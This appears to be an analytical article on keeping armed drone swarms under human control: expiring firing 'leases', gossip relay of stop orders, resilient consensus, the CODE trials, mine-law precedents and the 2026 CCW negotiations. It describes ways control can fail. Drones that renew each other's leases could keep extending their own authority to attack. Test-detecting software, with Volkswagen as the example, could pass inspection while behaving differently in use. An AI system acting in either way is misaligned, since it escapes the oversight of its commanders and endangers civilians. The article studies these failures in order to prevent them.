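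Blycha and colleagues made one of the most detailed recent proposals in November 2026. They would turn a mission plan into rules that a separate chip on the aircraft enforces, with or without a link. The rules set the area, period and kinds of target, and the machine's authority lapses at those limits if nobody can reach it. An order to withdraw authority takes effect only when the next message gets through. If the plan allows three hours, an aircraft that loses contact could keep its authority for up to three hours, which is a long time for a permission to attack. Their worked example is a fictional search and rescue drone, and they leave lethal weapons to a later paper.

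Oktenli's second article proposes the other extreme, in which the system would pause for a limited time before a high-stakes action and abort if authorization did not arrive. A person would have to approve any strike that risked irreversible harm, such as one near protected civilian infrastructure. This is close to a lease on a single action. Because approval would come just before the strike, a commander would be unlikely to change his mind in between, but a jammer near the target could block every attack.

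Oktenli wrote that American policy "describes a requirement without supplying a mechanism". In *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, he also claimed that no fielded system adjusts an autonomous machine's authority in proportion to how much its operators can trust it. He has an interest in saying so, because the paper is a research proposal that lists four provisional patents.

Leases also bear on a wider dispute about human control. According to a July 2026 article in Small Wars Journal, a bill before Congress exempts missile defense because some threats move too fast for a person to approve every shot. The article raised the question of which other missions could lawfully rely on limits that people set in advance. Under a lease, a defensive gun could fire at once at any incoming missile, but someone would have to confirm every few minutes that the gun should be active. People would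 still set the limits in advance, as the article advocates, but the gun's authority to fire would expire no more than one lease term after it lost contact.

Nobody appears to have published a trial of leases on an armed drone under jamming. A useful trial would record how often leases lapsed during attacks the commander still wanted, and how often they stopped attacks the commander had tried to call off. An army could run it without live weapons by logging when each drone would have had permission to fire.

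## Spreading orders and renewals through a partly connected swarm

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another as well as with people. If only three of 50 drones fly high enough to receive the command post's signal, they can relay orders and renewals to the other 47 behind a ridge. But the commander can't tell when a message reaches each drone, and some of the relaying drones may be faulty or under enemy control.

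### Gossip between neighbors

*Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance* (Demers, Gealy and colleagues, 1989; first published in 1987) addressed a similar problem at Xerox. The company kept copies of a directory on several hundred servers, and a change on one had to reach all the others. Mailing the change directly to every server was quick, but the network sometimes lost messages, and the sender didn't always have a complete list of servers. Demers and colleagues had each server regularly pick another at random and pass on recent changes, a method computer scientists call gossip.

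In the "push" version, each drone that has an order sends it to one randomly chosen drone per round. At first almost every message reaches a drone that lacks the order, so the number that have it doubles each round. Reaching most of *n* drones therefore takes about log₂(*n*) rounds. By then most messages go to drones that already have the order, and a drone that lacks it has about a 37% chance that nobody picks it in the next round. Reaching the last few takes about ln(*n*) more rounds, for a total of:

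log₂(*n*) + ln(*n*)

For 1,000 drones this is 10 + 6.9, or about 17 rounds. Bounds proved in *Asymptotics for Push on the Complete Graph* (2020) put the average number of rounds between 14.8 and 19.7. At one round a second, an order would reach all 1,000 drones in well under half a minute. A swarm of 50 needs about ten rounds.

This assumes that drones keep repeating the order. To reduce traffic, they might stop after one or more of their messages reach drones that already have it. In simulations with 1,000 servers, Demers and colleagues found that 18% never got an update if each server stopped after one such wasted message, and 0.12% never got it if each stopped after five. At the lower rate, a stop order would still miss about one drone in 1,000, leaving it free to attack. Their solution was for random pairs of servers to occasionally compare all their data, so that every update eventually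 gets to every server that others can still reach.

### Carrying an order until the next meeting

When drones are too far apart to form a continuous chain, they can use a store-and-carry network, in which a drone keeps a message in memory and passes it on when it comes within range of another.

Suppose each pair of drones meets at random at an average rate *b*. If *k* drones out of *n* have the order, there are *k*(*n* − *k*) pairs in which one drone has it and the other doesn't. The average wait until one of those pairs meets is 1/(*bk*(*n* − *k*)). *On the push&pull protocol for rumour spreading* (2014) adds up these waits for a network in which every pair can communicate. With a meeting rate of *b*, the average time to reach all *n* drones is:

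2*H*(*n* − 1) / (*bn*)

Here *H*(*n* − 1) is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*n* − 1). For 50 drones whose pairs each meet once an hour on average, *H*(49) is about 4.48, so the time is 2 × 4.48 ÷ 50, or 0.18 hours. That is about 11 minutes, even though any given pair takes an average of an hour to meet.

An order spreads slowly at the start and again at the end. When one drone has the order, the average wait for the next to get it is 73 seconds. The wait falls to about 6 seconds when 25 have it, then rises back to 73 seconds for the last drone.

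### Ridges, jammers and isolated drones

Both formulas assume that any drone is equally likely to contact any other. Real drones mostly contact those nearby, and a hill can separate whole groups. Suppose a ridge splits the 50 drones into two groups of 25. Every pair within a group still meets once an hour, but only one pair meets across the ridge, also once an hour. An order then takes about an hour and a half on average to reach every drone, and most of that time is the wait for that one pair to meet. *Simple, Fast and Deterministic Gossip and Rumor Spreading* (2012) describes networks in which such bottlenecks greatly increase the number of rounds gossip needs.

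Jamming also slows the spread. If each message has an independent 30% chance of arriving, push gossip needs about 49 rounds to reach 1,000 drones instead of 17. But losses from jamming aren't independent, because a jammer blocks many messages in the same area at once. Repeating a message may not help until the drones move or the jamming stops.

A drone that never comes within range of another drone carrying a stop order won't receive it, however many rounds the others complete, so the order can't protect anyone from that drone. An expiring lease still can, because the drone's own clock ends its permission to use force. After the last renewal, the time the commander must wait for every drone's permission to expire is no longer for 1,000 drones than for one.

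But the drones also need renewals, which may travel just as slowly. In the swarm of 50 without a ridge, a renewal takes 5.5 minutes on average to reach a given drone, by which time more than half of a ten-minute lease has passed. Suppose one drone is always in contact with the command post, which signs a new renewal every minute. With ten-minute leases, roughly one drone in 15 would have its weapon locked at any moment because no recent renewal had reached it. With five-minute leases, more than half would be locked. Commanders of a thinly connected swarm must therefore accept longer leases or many locked weapons, even without enemy jamming.

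### When orders conflict

Messages that travel by different routes can arrive in the wrong order. Suppose the command post orders an attack at 14:00 and cancels it at 14:03. A drone behind the ridge gets the cancellation from one neighbor at 14:06 and the older attack order from another at 14:08. If it obeyed whichever message arrived last, it would attack.

Version numbers keep a drone from acting on an attack order that arrives after its cancellation. If the command post signs the attack as order 41 and the cancellation as order 42, a drone that holds 42 rejects 41 whenever it arrives. Demers and colleagues used time stamps for the same purpose, with the later time replacing the earlier one, but this depends on accurate clocks. If a control station's clock ran an hour fast, an attack order signed at 14:00 would be stamped 15:00 and would override a stop order correctly stamped 14:30.

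Numbering orders doesn't resolve a conflict between two people who can both issue them. A colonel and his deputy who have lost contact with each other might both sign an order 43, one to attack and one to stop. The swarm needs a rule before takeoff for which order to follow. If stop orders always take priority, anyone with a valid key can halt the swarm, including an enemy who has stolen one. Giving attack orders priority lets a single mistaken officer overrule someone trying to prevent a disaster.

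A drone also has to keep a record that an order was canceled. If it simply erased order 41, the next neighbor it met might give it the order again. The Xerox servers had this problem with deleted directory entries, which could return from old copies on other servers. The team replaced each deleted entry with a "death certificate," a dated record of the deletion that spread like any other update. Keeping these records forever would have filled the servers' storage, but discarding them after a fixed time, such as 30 days, risked letting a copy older than that return.

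Leases make it easier to decide when a drone can delete a cancellation. If order 41 expires at 14:10, no copy of it can authorize an attack after that, so a drone can safely delete the cancellation of order 41 once its clock has passed 14:10. The drone should keep the highest order number it has received, which takes almost no memory.

### Why members must not issue renewals

A drone may pass on a renewal that the control station has signed, but it must never sign one itself. Suppose the designers let any drone with a valid lease renew a neighbor's lease for ten minutes. The control station sends its last renewal at 14:00, so drone A's lease runs until 14:10. At 14:09, A renews drone B's lease until 14:19. At 14:18, B renews A's lease until 14:28, which unlocks A's weapon after eight minutes. With more drones or earlier renewals, the swarm could avoid any gap. It could keep renewing its own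 authority until the fuel runs out, although no person has approved anything since 14:00.

The same thing can happen if drones pass on a genuine renewal but restart its term. If each copy lasts ten minutes after it arrives, a drone that receives the 14:00 renewal at 14:09 can attack until 14:19, and can pass on another ten minutes just before then. A signed, fixed expiry time prevents this, because every copy then expires at 14:10, no matter how many drones have carried it.

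If the drones carry only the station's public key, they cannot sign or extend a renewal. An enemy who captures a drone could still make it delete messages instead of relaying them. This would have the same effect as jamming on a neighboring drone that has no other source of messages.

### Agreement when some members are faulty or captured

Drones also have to agree on details that a commander may never sign, such as when to arrive at a meeting point. In a simple method, each drone repeatedly averages its figure with its neighbors' until all the figures match. But one captured drone that keeps reporting the same false time can gradually pull the whole swarm toward that time. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues warned in *Resilient Continuous-Time Consensus in Fractional Robust Networks* (2013) that many methods of reaching agreement fail after a security breach.

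Resilient consensus lets the normal members of a swarm agree even if a limited number of others are faulty or captured. W-MSR, a widely used method, assumes that each drone has at most *F* such neighbors. Each drone discards up to *F* of its neighbors' highest values above its own and up to *F* of the lowest below its own, then averages the rest.

Suppose *F* is 1 and five drones can all hear one another. Four of them propose 14:10, 14:11, 14:12 and 14:13, and a captured drone reports 15:00. A simple average is about 14:21, later than any of the other four drones proposed. The drone that proposed 14:11 discards 15:00 and 14:10, then averages the remaining three times to get 14:12.

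Discarding suspicious figures can also prevent agreement among honest drones. Suppose two groups of ten drones start with different times, 14:10 and 14:20. Each drone can hear all the others in its own group and one drone in the other group. With *F* at 1, each drone discards the only time that differs from its own, so the two groups never agree, even though every drone has ten neighbors and nobody has captured any. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) uses a similar example to show that having many connections doesn't guarantee agreement.

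*Resilient Average Consensus* (2022) credits LeBlanc and colleagues with the required property, network robustness. A network is *r*-robust if, for any two separate groups of members, at least one group contains a member with *r* or more neighbors outside that group. W-MSR is certain to work if the network is (2*F* + 1)-robust. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) reports that some networks that are only 2*F*-robust fail to reach agreement.

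To tolerate one bad neighbor, then, a swarm needs a 3-robust network, in which every drone has at least three neighbors. Fifty drones that could all hear one another would form a 25-robust network and could tolerate 12 bad members. If the same drones were strung out along a valley, each hearing only the one ahead and the one behind, they could tolerate none. Jamming can remove the connections this protection depends on just when the enemy has captured a drone.

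*Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024) notes that the method keeps the agreed value within the range of the normal drones' starting values. This is useful for agreeing on an arrival time, but the value can still be wrong if the normal drones' sensors are all wrong. Agreement among drones also can't replace a commander's signature. If 50 drones agree that a truck is a target, the swarm may have better evidence about the truck, but no person has authorized the attack.

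### DARPA's CODE trials

DARPA's CODE program tested how drones could continue a mission together after losing contact with people. Its software had to work over a very slow data link. According to DARPA (2018), teams led by Lockheed Martin and Raytheon flew early versions of the software on RQ-23 Tigershark drones at China Lake, California, where it controlled the drones' direction, altitude, speed and sensors.

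Three weeks of ground and flight tests followed at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) reported that up to six real aircraft flew alongside as many as 24 virtual ones. A human mission commander gave them objectives and supervised them at first. The testers then cut off communications and GPS for long periods. The aircraft had to navigate, search for targets behind simulated air defenses, and engage both planned targets and "pop-up" targets that appeared later. They shared information and divided the work without live human direction.

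In the final demonstration in February 2019, six Tigersharks flew with up to 14 virtual aircraft. The team made four runs, activating virtual targets, threats and countermeasures during each. DARPA (2019) said the swarm achieved its objectives even without communications or GPS. The program manager contrasted this with existing procedures, which needed at least one operator per aircraft. Previously, an aircraft that lost contact went back to its last programmed mission, but CODE let the group change its plan together.

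The tests are good evidence that a small group can keep coordinating without its commander, but weak evidence about how safely it would use force. The threats were simulated, and the aircraft had about a tenth of the speed and performance of those DARPA had in mind. DARPA's announcements do not report how often attacks were wrong or mention any attempt to call off a mission after the link failed. Under American policy, a real weapon that engaged a pop-up target no operator had selected would count as autonomous.

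### Cooperation in navigation and in attack

Drones in several Ukrainian systems cooperate to reach an area but decide nothing about an attack. Other Ukrainian systems also let software divide up an attack on a target that a person has chosen.

| System | What software coordinates | Who chooses the target | How people could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian supply flights | Routes that avoid collisions | Nobody; there is no attack | Over a protected link |
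| Pasika, from Sine Engineering | Flight to an area and waiting there | An operator | By not ordering a strike |
| Swarmer | Which drone attacks, and when | An operator | With an abort order, if it arrives |
| CODE trials | Routes, searches and attacks on virtual targets | A commander set objectives; software handled pop-up targets | Not while communications were down |
| Russia's V2U | The order in which drones attack | Software | No known way after launch |

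Group control of supply drones is the clearest example of cooperation in navigation. Texty.org.ua's *Ціла група дронів одночасно* (2026) reported in November that an operator marks an area on a map, and the system plans separate routes that avoid collisions and don't need GPS. The operator takes over each drone only in the last stage. According to Ukraine's defense ministry, one assault battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. But the drones rely on the protected link to navigate, so the result doesn't show that they could operate without it.

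Pasika brings FPV drones to a set area, where they circle and communicate by radio until an operator identifies targets and orders them to strike. A National Guard operator quoted in The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* called Pasika highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have moved too fast for individual drones. Because the drones wait for an order, jamming leaves them circling instead of attacking, if the software follows the same procedure when contact fails.

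Swarmer's software goes further by determining when each bomber drone attacks after the operator orders a strike. It bases the timing on the drone's distance, battery and remaining bombs. In a typical deployment, one drone scouts and two carry bombs, and the operator orders the strike on a target marked in the scout's video. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, which drew on a Wall Street Journal report, a Ukrainian officer said his unit had used the system more than 100 times. The Cipher Brief reported that these groups had three to eight drones.

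The operator can transmit to the swarm only once a minute, to limit exposure to jamming. If he spots a reason to stop just after a transmission, he may have to wait almost a minute to send an abort order, even over a perfect link. Without an abort order, the bombers continue until the software detects that the target has been destroyed. If the software misses the destruction, the attack could continue after the people around the target have surrendered.

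How widely Ukraine uses such swarms depends partly on what counts as a swarm. Swarmer's chief executive said its technology had been in combat since April 2024, but The Straits Times dated the first reported success of its three-drone group to 2025. In May 2026, the head of a Ukrainian defense AI center said swarms were still being tested, according to blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026). Swarmer's law firm, Mintz, said drones using the company's software had flown over 100,000 combat missions, but that figure doesn't separate swarm attacks from flights by single drones.

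Swarmer has tested larger groups, of up to 25 drones, and was preparing a test of 100. Sweden's armed forces unveiled a program in January 2025 that lets soldiers control up to 100 uncrewed aircraft, according to Forecast International. A Chinese state-owned developer says its swarms can recover from losses and interference by rearranging their network. It also acknowledged that swarms of different machines still have trouble when an enemy denies them communications, according to Global Times' *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*. These figures don't measure how many drones would receive a stop order under jamming.

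Russian claims about drone swarms need particular care. TASS's *Russian AI-assisted Geran UAV swarms manage to overload Ukrainian air defenses* relayed a Defense Ministry magazine's account of swarms of 20 to 30 Geran drones in February 2026, in which software assigned drones to scout, act as decoys or strike. The magazine offered no evidence that outsiders could check. Drones that arrive together need not be coordinating, and Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) criticized the routine use of "swarm" for large Russian raids. Bondar (2026) found no public evidence that the Russian company Kronshtadt had ever fielded the swarms it had promoted since 2021, in which a large drone would direct up to ten smaller ones.

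V2U drones coordinate without radio. Each has a different wing color, which sets its place in the queue. If the second drone sees the first miss the highest-priority target, it attacks that target itself. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead may jump the queue and take the drones behind it along. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found none of the communication parts that an operator would need to control them, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

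As with the Harpy, an enemy has no link to jam, but a commander has no way to send a stop order or a renewal. The designers of such a swarm could still set an expiry time for its authority before launch. The authority would have to last for the whole flight to the target, and nobody could shorten it if a ceasefire began on the way.

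## Weapons that the law requires to become harmless

Designers can give a weapon an expiry time even if nobody can reach it after launch. Treaties have required this of some weapons since 1907. Unlike a lease, this kind of limit is never renewed, so a jammer has no renewals to block, but a commander cannot extend the limit if an attack runs late.

### The one-hour rule of 1907

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Many drifted into shipping lanes, and at the Hague peace conference of 1907 the Chinese delegation said that they had killed hundreds of Chinese civilians. The conference adopted Hague Convention VIII, whose first article sets three limits:

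- An unanchored contact mine must become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it.
- An anchored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
- A torpedo must become harmless if it misses its mark.

The hour starts when control of the mine is lost, not when the mine is laid. A drone might similarly keep its permission to attack for a fixed time after losing its link. In an hour, however, a mine on a two-knot current drifts 3.7 kilometers, while a drone flying at 30 meters a second covers 108 kilometers and can search for targets on the way.

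The torpedo rule sets no time limit. If it applied to drones with target lock, a drone that lost or missed its marked truck would have to lock its weapon instead of attacking the next truck it detected.

The convention set no permitted failure rate, and it only required countries that did not yet have suitable mines to convert their stocks "as soon as possible". It applied only in wars where every country fighting had joined it. Russia had not, so the convention did not formally bind anyone in the First World War.

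### Land mines with two ways to stop working

Aircraft and artillery can scatter land mines over ground that nobody has marked or fenced. Amended Protocol II of 1996 regulates these "remotely delivered" mines. It is part of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular weapons through separate protocols.

Every remotely delivered anti-personnel mine must have two mechanisms. Self-destruction blows the mine up. Self-deactivation makes it inoperable because a part that it needs, such as a battery, runs out for good. The protocol's Technical Annex sets the limits:

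| Time after the mine is in place | Permitted failures among activated mines |
|---|---|
| 30 days | No more than 10% may have failed to destroy themselves |
| 120 days | No more than 1 in 1,000 may still work as a mine |

Of 10,000 activated mines, up to 1,000 may therefore remain after 30 days, and up to 10 may still work after 120 days. If exactly 10% fail to self-destruct, the backup has to disable 99% of those.

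Self-deactivation, the backup to self-destruction, is passive because an active mechanism can break. A mine needs a working timer and detonator to destroy itself, and a dead battery can disable both. But in a mine with an electric fuze, a dead battery also deactivates the mine, so stepping on it does not set it off. The explosive stays in the ground, though, and clearance teams still have to treat the mine as dangerous.

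The rules for anti-vehicle mines are looser. Remotely delivered ones need similar mechanisms only "to the extent feasible", and the annex gives no failure rates for them.

Self-destructing weapons have failed more often in the field than their makers' tests suggested. The US General Accounting Office (2002), in *Military Operations*, reported that American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. Contractors clearing one sector of Kuwait found well over a thousand that had not destroyed themselves. American officials have claimed failure rates far below one in 1,000, which would have left fewer than 118 in the whole war zone. The later 10% limit would have allowed 11,800. King, Dullum and Østern found a similar gap in *M85* (2007), a study of an Israeli cluster bomblet with a self-destruct fuze. Tests had suggested a failure rate of about 1%, but evidence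 from southern Lebanon pointed to about 10%.

Part of the gap may come from which mines people count. The annex covers only activated mines. A mine that hits a rock and never arms may have no timer running, but someone still has to find and remove it. A drone's time limit could also fail to start. If the limit begins when the link is lost, a drone that accepts forged heartbeats will never start counting. Starting the limit at launch avoids this problem.

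### The negotiating text of December 2025

From 2024 to 2026, the 1980 convention's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) drafted elements of a possible agreement. Its *Rolling text* (2025), dated December 18, recorded wording on which the group had reached provisional consensus. The text covered weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks.

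Under this text, states should limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake autonomously. The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention.

Limits on time, area and number of attacks can back one another up, because they fail for different reasons. A false satellite position can defeat the area limit, and a stopped clock can defeat the time limit, but neither fault affects a counter that locks the weapon after two attacks. However, the text gave no maximum for any of these limits, so a state could comply by setting a limit of a month and an area the size of a province.

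### What "and/or" permits

The December text also said that states should ensure people can deactivate these weapons "in a timely manner" and/or should build in mechanisms that make them destroy, deactivate or neutralize themselves. A state could therefore choose a remote off switch, an automatic mechanism or both.

Suppose a drone loses its link at 14:00 and is due to strike at 14:12, but its commander calls off the attack at 14:03. If its maker chose only the remote switch, the order to deactivate does not arrive and the strike goes ahead. If its maker chose only an automatic mechanism, the result depends on how soon the mechanism acts, which the text did not specify. With a six-hour timer, the drone still strikes. A manufacturer might even argue that a six-hour battery is enough, because the 1996 mine protocol gives battery exhaustion as an example of self-deactivation.

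A critic could answer that nobody can deactivate a jammed drone "in a timely manner", so a remote switch alone would not satisfy the clause. That reading is reasonable, but the clause did not mention jamming or lost contact, and a state could reply that its switch works in time whenever the link is working.

The original Protocol II of 1980 offered a similar choice for remotely delivered mines. One way to make them lawful was to fit a neutralizing mechanism, which could be automatic or controlled from a distance. The 1996 amendment required both automatic mechanisms in remotely delivered anti-personnel mines. Countries could delay full compliance for up to nine years, but these mines still needed one of the two mechanisms in the meantime. The December text returned to the looser 1980 formula, even though it covers weapons whose communication links an enemy has strong reason to attack.

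One reason to allow some flexibility is that a drone that destroys itself over a town may kill people. Another is that a gun that protects a ship from missiles would be of little use if it shut down permanently after an hour. A self-neutralization mechanism could instead lock the drone's weapon and leave the aircraft able to fly home. Negotiators could require such a mechanism only for weapons that may operate out of contact.

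### The text adopted in September 2026

The deactivation clause was still in the draft when the group's last session began on August 31. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross called the practical measures on human judgment and control essential and urged states to keep them. Human Rights Watch listed the ability to deactivate or neutralize the weapon among those measures in its September 1 statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

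The chair then made changes to win over the remaining objectors. On September 3, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that he had removed a paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall", while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria regretted the deletion and said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things.

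The group adopted its report by consensus, officially on September 4, although the meeting ran into the early hours of the next day. The text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the final report among the meeting's documents.

Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) has the fullest public comparison of the provisions that survived and those that the group cut. It does not mention deactivation among either. Human Rights Watch blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Delegates gave further details a week later at a preparatory meeting, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting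 Parties to the Convention*.

| Provision | December 2025 text | Accounts of the adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on duration, area and number of engagements | States should set them | Panama regretted the loss of some practical guidance on control, without naming these limits |
| Deactivation | Remote, automatic or both | None of these accounts mentions it |
| Changes to mission parameters by the weapon | None that are significant without a human | France listed this among the absent elements |
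| Law that human control must serve | International law, in particular the law of war | Only the law of war, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | Human Rights Watch said that the references had gone |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard for them | Human Rights Watch said that the reference had gone |

These accounts therefore do not settle whether the "and/or" clause survived. The chair told the preparatory meeting that the report still specified how people exercise control and judgment. Italy's delegate said that they could do so "directly or indirectly". If indirect control includes limits that people set before launch, a weapon that nobody can contact might still count as under human control. That control would then depend on how tight the limits were.

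The report's definition covers more weapons than one based on normal use would. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said shortly before the report was adopted that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", not on what it was designed for. A drone that needs an operator while connected but picks its own targets after losing its link would seem to qualify. Under the American directive, the test is instead whether a mode is "intended" to be autonomous.

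### Whether existing law is enough

Russia argued at the preparatory meeting that the law of war already applies fully to these weapons. It saw no convincing reason for new restrictions, and said that each state should decide for itself how people control its weapons.

The United States has taken a narrower position. It said in 2025 that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and not a requirement of the law of war, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It wanted the group to set out existing rules in detail, along with measures that help armies follow them. After the group adopted its report in September 2026, the United States praised the report's treatment of control and asked for more time to explain how existing rules apply.

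Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the report creates no new obligations. It reads "must" in the report as restating duties that states already have. In its view, nothing in the report requires constant direct human control or prevents a weapon from performing autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters a person authorized earlier. Turkey also opposed using the group's work as a step toward a binding agreement.

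There are some good reasons to rely on existing law. Whatever technology they use, commanders may not launch attacks whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires, and a general rule can adapt to weapons not yet invented. A single time limit would suit neither a short-range defensive gun nor a drone that searches for six hours very well.

But general law does not set numerical limits that engineers can design to. The law already prohibited indiscriminate attacks when governments wrote the 1996 limits for mines, and they still chose to specify 30 days, 120 days and the permitted failure rates. They could also set numerical limits for autonomous weapons, with different limits for different types.

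The Red Cross wants to go beyond existing law by banning autonomous weapons that target people and allowing the rest to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Its working paper gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A tank does not change in this way, so the rule would remove many of the cases in which an old authorization becomes dangerous, though not those in which a ceasefire begins or civilians gather next to the tank.

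Other countries wanted to start negotiating a treaty. By early September, 76 states supported this, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, according to Human Rights Watch. Austria warned that another round of discussion without a negotiating mandate would not resolve the open issues. Switzerland also wanted a binding agreement but was willing to combine it with political commitments.

### The November Review Conference

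The parties met in Geneva from November 16 and finished early on November 21. Khaama Press reported that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries favored binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. The convention works by consensus, so a single country could have blocked the proposal.

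The conference instead gave the group of experts two years to develop an instrument, possibly a binding protocol, and to recommend its legal nature. The conference president said in Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop".

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement remained possible, according to Anews. The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. The mandate requires the group to work on an instrument rather than just discuss the subject, but it does not guarantee that any agreement will be binding or include a time limit.

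Countries that want stronger rules could negotiate a treaty outside the forum. The group's chair had warned of this months earlier, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. Many governments did the same with mines in 1997. They thought the 1996 protocol too weak, so they agreed the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines even if they have self-destruct timers. The major military powers did not join, and several European countries have recently withdrawn because of the threat from Russia.

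### Checking a time limit in software

An inspector can test a mine's timer by arming a sample of mines and waiting. If 10% of the mines were faulty, there would be less than a 5% chance that 29 chosen at random would all destroy themselves, so 29 successes are good evidence that the failure rate is lower. The same method requires almost 3,000 mines without a failure to show that fewer than one in 1,000 still work after 120 days. Testing the backup separately against a 1% limit requires about 300, but combining the results assumes that the timer and the backup fail independently.

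This sampling works poorly for software because every drone runs the same code. If an inspector cuts the links of 29 drones in a warm hangar, all 29 may lock their weapons on time even if the code has a fault that appears only after a restart in extreme cold. The code may also detect that it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that did this and reduced pollution only during emissions tests.

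Reading the code would help, and an inspector could record a digital fingerprint of the approved version to compare with the software on other drones. But governments guard this code closely. Turkey said before the adoption that nothing in the September report should require states to share source code. An army could also load a different version after the inspector left.

A physical limit is harder to change in secret. A drone's firing circuit could run on its own non-rechargeable battery. If the circuit draws 2 watts and the battery holds 1 watt-hour, the weapon stops working after about 30 minutes, whatever the software does. An inspector could measure the battery and seal the compartment. The army could still break the seal and fit a larger battery, but it would have to do this to every drone, and a random inspection might reveal it.

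No inspector currently has the right to do any of this. The December text left each state to investigate possible violations through its own internal mechanisms and encouraged only a voluntary exchange of practice on legal reviews. Nakamitsu said that procedural disagreements at the November conference prevented the parties from reviewing how they were carrying out even the existing convention.

Outsiders might still catch some violations by watching. Suppose a treaty allowed a type of drone to attack for no more than 60 minutes after launch. If radar recorded a launch at 14:00 and the drone struck at 15:20, the track would be evidence of a breach. A lease is much harder to check, because an observer cannot tell whether someone renewed it at 15:15. An army could combine a fixed limit from launch, which other countries can observe, with shorter leases within that limit, which let its own commanders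 stop an attack.
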